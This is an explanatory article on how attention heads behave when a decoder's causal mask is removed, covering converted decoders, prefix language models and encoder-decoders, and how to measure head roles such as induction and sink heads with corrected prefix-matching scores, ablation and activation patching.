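# Removing the causal mask: how attention heads behave in converted decoders, prefix language models and encoder-decoders

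## The causal mask and the models that do without it

A causal mask is a rule inside a transformer, the neural network architecture behind today's language models. It lets each token (a word or piece of a word) attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Models that keep this mask throughout are called decoders, and they generate text from left to right. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention designs, describes causal attention as the dominant paradigm for large language models. Encoders such as BERT instead use bidirectional attention, in which every token can attend to every other token. People mostly use encoders to classify or compare texts rather than to write them.

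Several kinds of model fall between the two. Converted decoders are pretrained with a causal mask, which is then removed. Prefix language models use a single stack of layers, with bidirectional attention over the input and a causal mask over the continuation they generate. Encoder-decoders, such as T5, have a separate bidirectional stack for the input.

These models are useful to people who study attention heads, the components that move information from token to token. The best-known descriptions of what particular heads do each come from one kind of model, usually an ordinary decoder or a BERT-like encoder, so an explanation that relies on a head's role may fail in a model with a different mask. For example, an engineer might turn a decoder into a text encoder for a search engine and explain its mistakes by citing a head that someone else found in the original decoder. The engineer would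 be assuming that the head still does the same job once later tokens are visible, which needs to be tested.

### One attention head

A transformer stores one vector per token, called the token's hidden state, and updates these vectors in a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, then a feed-forward step processes each token separately. The attention step consists of several heads that run in parallel. The original transformer has eight heads in each layer (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*). The base version of BERT has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, for a total of 144.

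A head begins by multiplying each hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for every token. The query of token *i* and the key of token *j* then produce a score, their dot product divided by the square root of their dimension:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Without the division, scores would tend to grow with the dimension and leave the next step, the softmax, with very small gradients to train on. The softmax takes all the scores of one query, exponentiates them and divides each by the total, so that the resulting weights are positive and add up to one. The head's output for token *i* is the average of the value vectors under those weights. For all tokens at once, with the mask as a matrix *M*:

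$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

*M* is 0 for every permitted pair of tokens and −∞ for every forbidden pair. The exponential of −∞ is zero, so a forbidden token gets a weight of exactly zero. Vaswani and colleagues left *M* out of their formula and instead described in words how the forbidden scores are set to −∞ before the softmax. Code can use a large negative number in place of −∞. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) uses minus one billion in its code listing. Finally, the layer joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the result to the hidden state.

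*M* is not learned. Anyone who has a decoder's weights can test the mask's effect by replacing *M* with zeros and running the model.

### Three masks for one sentence

The example below uses the sentence "The dog chased a cat", with each word as one token. Each row is a query, and the five columns under each heading are the keys in sentence order. In the prefix mask, "The dog chased" is the input and "a cat" is the continuation.

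```
query     causal                 bidirectional          prefix
The        0  -∞  -∞  -∞  -∞      0   0   0   0   0      0   0   0  -∞  -∞
dog        0   0  -∞  -∞  -∞      0   0   0   0   0      0   0   0  -∞  -∞
chased     0   0   0  -∞  -∞      0   0   0   0   0      0   0   0  -∞  -∞
a          0   0   0   0  -∞      0   0   0   0   0      0   0   0   0  -∞
cat        0   0   0   0   0      0   0   0   0   0      0   0   0   0   0
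```

The causal mask permits 15 of the 25 pairs and the prefix mask 18. Under the causal mask, "The" (top row) can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is one in every head, whatever the scores. The bottom row is the same under all three masks, so removing the causal mask changes nothing for the last token in the first layer. Its attention changes from the second layer on, because the other tokens' hidden states have changed by then.

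For the tokens in between, removing the mask adds links to later tokens and, if the scores stay the same, lowers the weights on earlier ones, because the softmax makes the weights sum to one. Suppose the query "chased" in one head has scores of 1, 2, 0, 1 and 3 against the five keys. Under the causal mask, the weights on "The", "dog" and "chased" are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. Under bidirectional attention, the five weights are 0.08, 0.22, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.59. Two thirds of the attention has moved to later tokens. This fraction is the future attention share, which is always zero under a causal mask. The weight on "dog" has fallen from 0.67 to 0.22, although its score and the ratios among the three earlier tokens' weights are unchanged. A raw drop in attention to an earlier token is therefore weak evidence that a head has changed how it scores tokens.

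Removing the causal mask also has an indirect effect that attention weights do not show. Under the mask, a token's hidden state at every layer depends only on that token and the ones before it. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced T5, calls this a frequently cited drawback of using an ordinary language model on tasks with a given input, because the model's representation of the input is unnecessarily limited. Without the mask, hidden states from the first layer upwards can contain information about later tokens. A head in a higher layer can therefore keep exactly the same attention pattern, attending only to the left, and now pass on information about tokens to the right, because the values it averages already contain it.

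### The three attention blocks of an encoder-decoder

The encoder-decoder described by Vaswani and colleagues has two stacks of layers and three kinds of attention. In the encoder's self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from the input text, and the mask is bidirectional. In the decoder's self-attention, they all come from the output text, and the mask is causal. Cross-attention connects the two stacks by taking queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder's final output, and every output position may attend to every input position.

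When an encoder-decoder translates "That is good." into "Das ist gut.", the decoder position that produces "gut" can attend to the whole English sentence through cross-attention, but only to the German words produced so far through self-attention. A prefix language model does much the same with a single stack, which applies one set of weights to both texts and uses one attention operation in place of the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention.

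A claim about "the heads of T5" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the block. The decoder's self-attention heads are the most comparable to those of an ordinary decoder, but T5's cross-attention does some of the work that self-attention does in an ordinary decoder.

### Names for what heads do

A head role is a function attributed to one attention head. Both the head's attention pattern and the effect of disabling the head should support it. Published roles differ in how much of this evidence they have.

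A positional head attends to a fixed relative position, almost always a direct neighbour. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. A previous-token head is a positional head that attends to the token just before the query. A next-token head cannot exist under a causal mask, but BERT has no such mask. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found four BERT heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next token.

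A syntactic head attends to the token in a particular grammatical relation to the query more often than a guess based on typical distance would pick it. In BERT, Clark and colleagues found one head that gave the most attention to the correct noun for 94.3% of determiners, such as "the", compared with 51.7% for always picking the next word. Another head attended from a direct object to its verb with 86.8% accuracy. In "The dog chased a cat", the determiner head attends rightwards from "The" to "dog", which a causal mask forbids, while the object head attends leftwards from "cat" to "chased", which the mask permits. A decoder with the mask could still represent the link between determiner and noun, but a head would have to attend from the noun back to the determiner. No single head in BERT covered all of grammar. The best one recovered 34.5% of all dependency links, compared with 26.3% for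 always picking the word to the right.

In a text of the form A B … A, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by these two properties, measured on repeated random text. The mechanism needs two layers. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about A into the hidden state of B, and the induction head then matches the second A to that information. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) stresses that induction heads are ordinary heads that learn this behavior in training, not a special component. Their role depends on the causal mask, because predicting the token after the second A from earlier text is useful when the decoder can't see that token. Without the mask, the second A can attend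 to it directly unless something else hides it.

An attention sink is a token, often the first one, that receives much attention while contributing little content. A sink head is a head that sends most of its attention to such a token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) emphasizes the mismatch between attention and content because informative tokens can also attract attention. It cites a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used language models the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces this to the shape of the causal mask, which lets every later token attend to the first but lets the first attend only to itself. This makes the first token a stable place to put surplus attention. If that is the whole explanation, removing the mask should weaken the sink.

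These findings all concern single heads, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. When Voita and colleagues pruned heads from a translation encoder, those with clear positional and syntactic functions were the last to be removed. Pruning 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a score for translation quality, by only 0.15 points. Olsson and colleagues disabled heads more than 50,000 times across 34 transformers, and they call their evidence causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones. The evidence for BERT's syntactic heads comes from attention patterns alone, so by the standard above they are candidates for a role.

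### Training objectives

Decoders learn by next-token prediction. For a text of tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the loss is

$$-\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

and the causal mask lets the model compute all terms of the sum in one pass without access to the answers. With bidirectional attention this objective is useless. The position that has to predict "chased" could attend to "chased" and copy it. Anyone who trains a model with later tokens visible has to hide the answer in some other way, so a change of mask during training nearly always brings a change of objective with it.

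Masked language modelling, BERT's objective, hides some of the tokens, typically 15%, and trains the model to restore them from the context on both sides. This masking replaces tokens in the input and is unrelated to the matrix *M*. Masked next-token prediction (MNTP) hides tokens in the same way but predicts each one from the position before it. If "chased" is hidden in the example sentence, masked language modelling predicts it from the third position, its own, while MNTP predicts it from the second, that of "dog". BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024) chose MNTP for *LLM2Vec*, a recipe for converting decoders, because a pretrained decoder already uses each position to predict the next token. Samuel and Charpentier (2025) prove in *Dual-Objective Language Models* that this shifted arrangement is as expressive as standard masked language modelling.

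Some converted decoders are trained without the shift. *DMRetriever* (2025), a family of search models for disaster management, includes converted Qwen3 decoders trained with ordinary masked language modelling. This difference could be important for studying heads, because a decoder's heads developed to predict the next token, while masked language modelling trains the model to predict each masked token at its own position.

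Span corruption, T5's objective, removes short runs of tokens and puts a placeholder in each gap. For "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", the encoder might receive the sentence with placeholders in place of "for inviting" and "last", and the decoder has to produce each missing run after its placeholder. Prefix language modelling cuts a text at a random point, lets all the tokens before the cut attend to one another, and trains the model to generate the rest. From the same sentence, "Thank you for inviting" would be the prefix and "me to your party last week" the target.

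Contrastive training pulls the representations of matching texts together and pushes others apart, without predicting any tokens. BehnamGhader and colleagues use an unsupervised version, which creates each matching pair by running one sentence through the model twice with different random parts of the network switched off. The other sentences in the batch serve as non-matches. The loss is computed on a summary vector for the whole text, so it does not directly train any single position to encode information about its neighbour.

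### What changes along with the mask

An ordinary decoder and BERT differ in mask, weights, objective, training data and position encoding. If BERT has a next-token head and a decoder doesn't, the mask is enough to explain it. But if they differ in how many previous-token heads they have, or which layers contain them, any of the other differences could be responsible. The intermediate models help narrow down the cause.

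| Model | Mask | Weights | Objective | Position encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoder, for comparison | Causal | Its own | Next-token prediction | Often rotary; training covers only keys at or before the query |
| Untrained unmasked decoder | Bidirectional | Identical to the decoder's | No further training | Same method, now also in use for keys after the query |
| Retrained converted decoder | Bidirectional | Start from the decoder's and then move | MNTP or masked language modelling, contrastive training, or a sequence of these | Same method; training now covers both directions |
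| Prefix language model | Bidirectional in the prefix, causal after it | Usually its own; one set for both parts | Prefix language modelling or a form of span corruption | Varies; both directions in the prefix, backwards only after it |
| Encoder-decoder | Bidirectional encoder, causal decoder, unrestricted cross-attention | Usually a separate set for each stack | Span corruption in T5, translation in the original | Varies; T5 adds a learned number to each score according to distance |

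These models are loosely natural experiments, because engineers built most of them for other reasons, such as better search or translation, and happened to vary the mask. Each row allows a different comparison. A retrained converted decoder descends from a known decoder, so a researcher can compare the same head before and after conversion. To tell whether a change came from seeing future tokens or from the new objective, the researcher also needs a control model that had the same extra training but kept its causal mask. A prefix language model uses the same head with bidirectional attention in the prefix and causal attention in the rest of the text, so both can be compared within one text. In an encoder-decoder, the bidirectional and causal heads are trained together but have different weights, so a researcher cannot compare the same head under both masks.

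Even if two models are trained from scratch and differ only in the mask, their heads can't be matched by position. Each training run assigns roles to heads afresh, so the third head of a layer in one model has no particular connection to the third head of that layer in the other. The T5 paper came close to this setup with a causal language model and a prefix language model that had the same size and used the same amount of computation. Its results are task scores, but access to the attention weights wouldn't solve the matching problem.

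Only untrained unmasking starts from an ordinary decoder and changes the mask alone. Every weight stays as it was, so any difference in a head's attention on the same text must come from *M*, either directly or through the altered hidden states below it. The catch is in the last column of the table. Rotary position encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with their position, and with *R* for that rotation the score depends only on the offset between the two tokens:

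$$(R_i q_i) \cdot (R_j k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k_j)$$

Under a causal mask, the offset *j* − *i* is never positive. The formula still gives scores for positive offsets, but training never shaped them, so a head that reliably attends to the previous token might give the next token a high score or a low one. The higher layers also receive hidden states unlike those in training. Removing the mask without further training therefore shows what the mask was blocking in a given set of weights. It is weaker evidence of what heads would do in a model that had learned to use later tokens. BehnamGhader and colleagues found that task scores drop for many converted decoders until the models learn to use those tokens.

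Published labels do not always show whether a model was retrained after its causal mask was removed. In *BidirLM*, Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues (2026) compare several conversions of Gemma3 and Qwen3 decoders, including "Bi+Base", the original model with bidirectional attention switched on. For most tasks, they fine-tune all of Bi+Base's weights before evaluating it, so those scores belong in the row for retrained models.

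## How to measure a head's role when attention can run both ways

To measure a head's role under bidirectional attention, a researcher chooses which models or masks to compare, scores every head under each mask, and subtracts the score that a head with no preference would get. The researcher then disables or patches the head to test whether the model depends on it. Most tools for this come from work on ordinary decoders, and some give wrong results when a head can attend to later tokens.

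### Fixing the comparison

The cleanest comparison is untrained unmasking, in which the same weights process the same text under each mask. The token sequences must match exactly, including any special tokens at the beginning and end, because heads often give these a lot of attention. Under a causal mask, padding added at the end of a text to bring a batch to equal length cannot affect the real tokens before it. Setting *M* to zero everywhere would let every real token attend to the padding, so *M* has to stay at −∞ in the padding columns.

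The first layer offers a check on the setup. The hidden states that enter it don't depend on the mask, so each head computes the same scores in both runs. Write $a_{ij}$ for the unmasked weight that query *i* gives to token *j*. Dividing the weights on the query and earlier tokens by their sum must then return the causal weights exactly:

$$\tilde a_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{k \le i} a_{ik}}, \qquad j \le i$$

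For "chased" in the earlier example, this gives back 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, up to rounding. A mismatch in the first layer points to a mistake in the code, but in higher layers it is a finding, because the head now scores earlier tokens differently.

A retrained converted decoder differs from the original in its training objective and often its data, as well as its mask, so it needs the causal control model described earlier. The control is still needed when a head's weights have barely changed, because the same weights can produce a different attention pattern from different hidden states. Heads can't be matched between models trained separately, but researchers can still compare how many heads in each model score above a given threshold.

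### Direction, distance and sinks

The future attention share of a query is the sum of its weights on later tokens:

$$F_i = \sum_{j>i} a_{ij}$$

A head's share is the average of this over many queries and texts. It needs a baseline, because a query near the start of a text has more later tokens to attend to than one near the end. The baseline is the share of a head that spreads its attention evenly, which is (*n* − *i*)/*n* at position *i* in a text of *n* tokens. For "chased", the third of five tokens, that is 40%, compared with the 67% in the example. Averaged over all positions, the baseline is just under 50%.

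An attention sink at the first token lowers a head's future share (the fraction of its attention on later tokens) even if the head has no leftward preference among the other tokens. A head that sends 70% of its attention to the first token cannot have a future share above 30%. Reporting the share again with sink tokens excluded and the remaining weights rescaled distinguishes a sink from a general leftward preference.

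The share also can't distinguish a next-token head from one that attends far ahead. For this, a researcher needs the profile of attention by distance, which gives the average weight at each offset *d*:

$$D(d) = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_i a_{i,\,i+d}$$

Here $N_d$ is the number of token pairs at that offset. Without this division, long distances would look unimportant only because fewer token pairs are that far apart. A text of 200 tokens has 199 pairs at offset +1 but only 50 at +150. The profiles of previous-token and next-token heads peak at −1 and +1, respectively. In T5, part of the profile comes directly from the learned position biases.

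A sink score measures how much attention a single token receives. Many definitions cover only the first token, so they would not detect a sink that has moved to another position. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, use a criterion that works at any position. They first average attention over the heads in a layer, then average the attention each token receives over all queries. They call a token a sink if its average exceeds the mean of the other tokens by a set threshold. For studying head roles, it is better not to average over heads, and to record the largest average in each head and the token that receives it.

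The mask changes the baseline here too. If a head spreads its attention evenly over every token it can attend to, the first of 200 tokens receives 2.9% on average under the causal mask, because early queries have few other tokens to attend to. Under bidirectional attention it receives 0.5%. Removing the mask therefore cuts the first token's raw score to about a sixth, even in a head that never had a sink.

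Averaging attention over heads can create patterns that no head has. If one head attends only to the previous token and another only to the next, their average looks like a head with a symmetrical local window. Averaging can also hide a strong pattern that occurs in only a few heads. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) found that a single key position dominated only about 3% to 5% of heads in each image-generating model it examined. Averaged attention maps, such as those of Lin and colleagues (2025), can therefore support a claim about a layer but not about an individual head.

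Averaging over queries carries a similar risk. Masked diffusion models use bidirectional attention and generate text by filling in masked tokens over several passes. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes heads in these models in which masked tokens attend to one sink and visible tokens to another. If a text contains masked tokens, the two groups of queries need separate scores.

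### Prefix matching with copies on both sides

The prefix-matching score identifies possible induction heads in decoders. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, give the procedure in full, following Olsson and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. Draw a sequence of distinct random tokens, leaving out the 4% most common and 4% least common in the vocabulary, so that memorized phrases cannot help.
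2. Repeat the sequence four times and run the model on the result.
3. For each token from the second copy onwards, add up the head's attention to the tokens that followed the same token in earlier copies.
4. Average over these tokens, and then over many random sequences.

Olsson and colleagues used ten sequences of 25 tokens, while Bansal and colleagues used 100 sequences of 25 to 223 tokens to test OPT-66B, a decoder with 4,608 heads. Only a small set of OPT-66B's heads scored high, all in the upper half of the network.

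*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) used sequences of 50 tokens. A sequence of that length, repeated four times, fills 200 positions. The token at position 120 also appears at positions 20, 70 and 170. Under the causal mask, the targets for a query at position 120 are positions 21 and 71. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the 120 available tokens scores 2/120, or 1.7%.

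Without the mask, the same definition also counts the token after the query, at position 121, and the token after the last copy, at 171. Attention spread evenly over all 200 tokens now scores 4/200, or 2%. This small rise in the baseline is easy to subtract, but position 121 causes a much bigger problem because it is the next token. A head that always attends one token ahead, without comparing any tokens, puts all its weight on 121 and scores 100%. Subtracting the 2% baseline leaves 98 percentage points, the same score a perfect induction head would get.

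The remedy is to exclude the query's own successor from the targets and to score earlier and later copies separately:

$$P_i^{\text{earlier}} = \sum_{\substack{j<i\\ x_j=x_i}} a_{i,j+1} - \frac{m_i^{\text{earlier}}}{n}, \qquad P_i^{\text{later}} = \sum_{\substack{j>i\\ x_j=x_i}} a_{i,j+1} - \frac{m_i^{\text{later}}}{n}$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position *i*, and the two *m* values count the targets on each side. The query at 120 has two earlier targets and one later one, with baselines of 1% and 0.5%. Position 121 still counts among the 200 tokens that could receive attention. Removing it there too and rescaling the rest would mean dividing by zero for a head that attends only to the next token.

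The table gives the result for five invented heads, in percentage points above the baseline.

| Where the head puts its weight | Naive score: 21, 71, 121, 171 | Earlier copies: 21, 71 | Later copy: 171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all 200 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All on 121 | +98 | −1 | −0.5 |
| All on 71 | +98 | +99 | −0.5 |
| All on 171 | +98 | −1 | +99.5 |
| 60% on 121, 40% on 71 | +98 | +39 | −0.5 |

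The next-token head in the second row falls from +98 to a combined −1.5. The last row could be an induction head that now puts some of its weight on the next token but still scores the earlier copies the same way. Dividing its weights by their sum over positions 1 to 120 would show this, because position 71 would again have 100%.

The simplest correction for chance is to subtract the attention each token would get if the head attended evenly, but few heads do. Pouw and colleagues compare the attention on each target with the attention on a randomly chosen earlier token. In an unmasked model, the random token should come from the same side as the target. For a non-repeated control, which corrects for more, the researcher runs 200 distinct tokens, measures the attention at the same positions and subtracts it. This cancels out any preference for a fixed distance, whether for the next token or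 for the token 49 places back, which is a target in the example. Varying the length of the sequence, as Bansal and colleagues did, corrects for a preference for the token 49 places back but not for the next token, because position 121 is one step ahead whatever the length.

The right target also depends on which position the model predicts from. In an ordinary decoder, and in one retrained with MNTP, position 120 predicts the token at 121, so the useful targets are the tokens after the other copies, at 21, 71 and 171. With ordinary masked language modelling, position 120 predicts its own hidden token, so the useful targets are the copies at 20, 70 and 170. A researcher who applies the decoder's score to a model trained this way could conclude that induction has disappeared when its target has only moved by one position.

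Even a correct prefix-matching score measures only where an induction head attends, not how it affects the prediction. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads to the training examples that shaped them, found that a measure based on prefix matching alone worked less well than one that included the head's output. Bansal and colleagues compute a separate copying score for the output. They pass random tokens through a head, convert its output into scores for the vocabulary and check whether the score of the most-attended token rises relative to those of the other tokens the head could attend to. Their code compares only tokens up to the query, so for an unmasked model it would need to include the whole text. In OPT-66B, far more heads scored high on copying than on prefix matching, and only heads that score high on both are plausible induction heads.

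### Where BERT's heads attend

BERT never had a causal mask, yet its heads don't attend evenly to both sides, so causal pretraining may not be why a converted decoder's heads still attend mostly to the left. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, found that heads in BERT's early layers gather more from past tokens and most heads in its later layers gather more from future ones. In the second layer, three of the twelve heads gave almost no attention to future tokens.

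They used the base version of BERT without fine-tuning, on 1,800 examples from a dataset of sentence pairs. For each head, they computed the distance profile described above, dividing by the number of token pairs at each offset. They then calculated the profile's center of mass, which is the average offset weighted by attention, and averaged it over the heads in each layer. With depth, the center moved from preceding tokens to following ones. German and Arabic versions of BERT showed the same trend.

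These profiles describe single heads, while the past-then-future trend describes layer averages. Part of the shift to the right may come from the separator token that closes BERT's input. Pascual and colleagues note that some heads give most of their attention to separators and to the input's first token, and the procedure they describe doesn't exclude these tokens. This matters because a small weight 40 tokens away moves a center of mass as much as a large weight nearby. Pascual and colleagues suggest that BERT, like humans, processes language from left to right, but the profiles can't support a claim that broad. The result is still a useful reference point, because it means that an early-layer lean to the left isn't enough to show that a head's bias is left over from causal pretraining. The original decoder or a causal control would be a better comparison.

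The same study shows why attention weight is a poor measure of an input token's influence. Pascual and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each token would alter a head's output. When they measured the effect of the hidden states entering the head, the correlation with attention weights was above 0.85 for 90% of heads. When they measured the effect of the original input tokens instead, the correlation fell quickly with depth, to a median below 0.25 in the last four layers. By then each hidden state contains information from many tokens, so the future attention share describes which hidden states a head attends to but doesn't establish which words influence its output.

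When a text has more tokens than a head has dimensions, different attention patterns can produce the same output. Pascual and colleagues therefore limited their examples to 64 tokens, the dimension of a BERT head. The heads of OPT-66B have a dimension of 128, so a prefix-matching test with 200 tokens exceeds that dimension. The test's scores can still pick out candidate heads, but a difference between two attention patterns may not affect the rest of the model.

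### Disabling a head

Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, ask separately whether a head attends to a relation, whether that attention is necessary for the task, and whether it is beneficial. The head's average attention weight measures the first. To test the other two, they force the weight on the chosen tokens to a fixed value and leave all other tokens' scores unchanged. The attention is necessary if accuracy falls when the weight is 0.01, and more of it is beneficial if accuracy rises when the weight is 0.99. In the decoders they studied, a head's average attention to a relation did not reliably track its effect on translation.

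Bansal and colleagues disabled whole heads by setting their outputs to zero, as did Pouw and colleagues in their study of SpiritLM, a decoder for speech and text. Disabling the 50 SpiritLM heads with the highest prefix-matching scores caused a large drop in the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Disabling 50 random heads had only a small effect, which shows that the drop was specific to the chosen heads. However, zero can be an unusual output for a head. If later layers rely on a head's steady output, as they might with a sink head, zeroing it does damage unrelated to the information the head carries. Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the output with its average over other texts. When comparing masks, a researcher should compute that average separately under each mask.

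After disabling the head, a researcher also needs a replacement for next-token loss, which no longer works under bidirectional attention. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, developed one for small masked diffusion models. They repeated a sequence of 256 random tokens once, hid some tokens in one copy and measured how much the other copy helped the model restore them. Their induction score is the gain in log probability over a non-repeated control with the same positions hidden. The score is in nats, and a gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Hiding tokens in the second copy tests induction from the past, and hiding them in the first tests induction from the future.

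With two layers, the models scored 4.13 nats from the past and 4.07 from the future, so induction worked about equally well in both directions. Mean ablation identified the heads responsible. Each of the six models analyzed in detail had one dominant previous-token head and one dominant next-token head in its first layer. These heads wrote information about the neighboring tokens into the hidden states. Four or five heads in the next layer used that information to find the matching place in the other copy. Each put 25% to 70% of its attention on the answer there, compared with about 3% for the next-highest head.

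This circuit makes the mistake at position 121 more serious. In the two-layer models, disabling the next-token head lowered the induction score by 1.6 to 2.1 nats, out of about 3.5 to 3.9. A researcher who used the naive prefix-matching score would see a near-perfect attention pattern and find that removing the head damages induction. The head would appear to meet both conditions for being an induction head, but it only supplies information to the induction heads and does no matching itself. Only the split score or a check of the offset can distinguish the two kinds of head.

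Catruna and Radoi ran causal tests on single heads, but only in attention-only models with at most three layers, which they trained from scratch. Their comparison decoders had the same architecture and data but differed in both mask and objective. The study shows that bidirectional heads can learn two-way induction, but not whether a pretrained decoder's induction heads acquire it after conversion.

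In an unmasked decoder, a researcher can restore the causal mask in one head and leave every other head bidirectional, which is more targeted than disabling the whole head. If the model's behavior changes, that head's direct attention to later tokens mattered. The masked head can still receive information about later tokens through the hidden states it reads.

Removing a single head often makes little difference in a large model. When Bansal and colleagues removed heads from OPT-66B, starting with the least important, average accuracy barely changed until about 70% were gone. Heads can also compensate for one another. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports that in a Pythia decoder with 160 million parameters, some heads lost induction strength while others gained it. A null result for one head is therefore weak evidence that the head has no role. After retraining, it is also worth checking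 whether another head has taken over the role.

### Patching when one change reaches every token

To test a component's role with activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a clean text and on a corrupted version of it, for example with one name changed. The researcher then reruns the corrupted text, replacing that component's activation with its value from the clean run. If the original answer returns, the component carried relevant information.

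If the two texts differ only at position 120, an ordinary decoder has identical hidden states at positions 1 to 119 in both runs. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) points out that patching these positions is therefore pointless, though it can serve as a check, since any effect must come from a bug. Without the mask, all 200 positions can differ after the first layer. An effect at position 30 then no longer means that the model computes anything specific there, because the hidden state may just contain a trace of the changed token. Patching one position may also achieve little if the other 199 carry the corrupted information.

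One way to deal with this is to patch positions in groups. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) compares clean and corrupted texts token by token, separates the positions that changed from those that didn't, and patches each group as a whole at a given layer. In an unmasked model, comparing the two effects layer by layer would show how far the relevant information has moved from the changed tokens to the others. Because this method patches hidden states, it doesn't identify the heads that moved the information. Identifying them requires patching the outputs of individual heads.

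Under any mask, patching results depend on how the input is corrupted. The original and corrupted texts need the same number of tokens so that their positions correspond. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) presents evidence that adding random noise to the input pushes a model's internal activity outside its normal range, which is a reason to swap in a comparable token instead. It also suggests that corrupting different tokens traces different information, so one patching map doesn't fully describe a head's role.

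When the mask is removed without further training, the causal and unmasked runs can use the same text and differ only in the mask. Replacing a head's output in the unmasked run with its output from the causal run then tests whether that head contributes to the change in the model's behavior. The inserted output comes from hidden states that never occur in the unmasked run, so repeating the test on randomly chosen heads is as important a control here as in ablation.

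### Studies of converted decoders

A brief search found no published study that follows individual heads as a decoder becomes a text encoder, or that compares the same heads inside and outside the prefix of a prefix language model. The closest match is *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026), which studies decoders that other groups had retrained as masked diffusion models. It compares Qwen2.5-7B with its descendant Dream, and LLaMA-2-7B with its descendant DiffuLLaMA.

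They examined connections between components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks). They used a gradient-based method to estimate how much each connection contributed to the difference in the model's output between a clean and a corrupted text, and kept the 1,000 connections with the largest estimates for each model and task. They used only examples that both models in a pair answered correctly. For the diffusion models, they also kept the masked positions the same in the clean and corrupted texts.

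The number of connections that survived conversion depended on the task. When the task was to complete a short story with the right name, which the model can work out from the preceding text, Qwen and Dream shared about 320 of their 1,000 connections. Disabling the shared ones cut accuracy to 28.1%, while disabling the same number of unshared ones left it at 92.4%. When the task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, where each choice depends on the whole expression, they shared only about 16, and the average layer of the important components moved from 16.5 to 4.8. LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA showed a similar shift towards early layers on the number task, but shared only about 160 connections on the name task.

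The overlap between components is less clear than the overlap between connections. Qwen and Dream shared about 19 of their 100 most important components on the name task and about 17 on the number task. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with 28 heads and one feed-forward block, so two random sets of 100 components would share about 12. By this measure, the overlap is only a little above chance on both tasks.

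Kong and colleagues also projected the outputs of important components onto the vocabulary. On the name task, once a name had appeared, components in the original decoders favored names much more strongly than those in the converted models, with a median score of 0.90 for Qwen and 0.31 for Dream. This suggests that specialized roles become weaker or more spread out after conversion, but they treat the projection as a diagnostic and do not assign definitive roles to individual heads. They attribute the differences to the retraining as a whole, because the objective, data and generation method all changed together. The study is evidence that conversion can reorganize a decoder's computation, but it does not show how much of that comes from removing the mask.

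## Switching the mask off without retraining

Removing the causal mask from a pretrained decoder, with no other change, makes every head mix in information from later tokens. In the first layer, the head's attention scores determine the result exactly. In higher layers, the head's inputs also change, so the result has to be measured. Most decoders tested this way represent text worse afterwards. Mistral-7B represents it better, and nobody has yet established why. The published tests report task scores and hidden states, so the statements below about single heads come from the formulas and invented examples.

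### What changes in one head

For the query at position *i*, let *E* be the sum of the exponentiated scores of all tokens up to and including the query, and *L* the same sum for later tokens. The future attention share, written *m* here, is then

$$m_i = \frac{L_i}{E_i + L_i}, \qquad E_i = \sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}, \qquad L_i = \sum_{j > i} e^{s_{ij}}$$

Under the causal mask, the softmax divides each exponentiated score by *E*. Without the mask it divides by *E* + *L*, which multiplies every weight on an earlier token by the same factor, 1 − *m*. The head's new output is therefore a mixture:

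$$o_i^{\text{unmasked}} = (1 - m_i)\, o_i^{\text{causal}} + m_i\, \bar v_i^{\text{later}}$$

The last term contains the average of the later tokens' value vectors, weighted by the head's scores among those tokens. This average is what the head would output if it could attend only to later tokens. Removing the mask changes the head's output by *m* times the difference between this average and the causal output. The output can therefore change little either because the head gives later tokens little weight or because those tokens contain much the same information as the earlier ones.

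Suppose a head gives every token in a 100-token text a score of zero. For the query at position 20, *E* is 20 and *L* is 80, so *m* is 0.80 and the old output makes up only a fifth of the new one. At position 90, *m* is 0.10, and at the last token it is zero. If nothing else differs between positions, removing the mask disturbs the head's output most at the beginning of a text.

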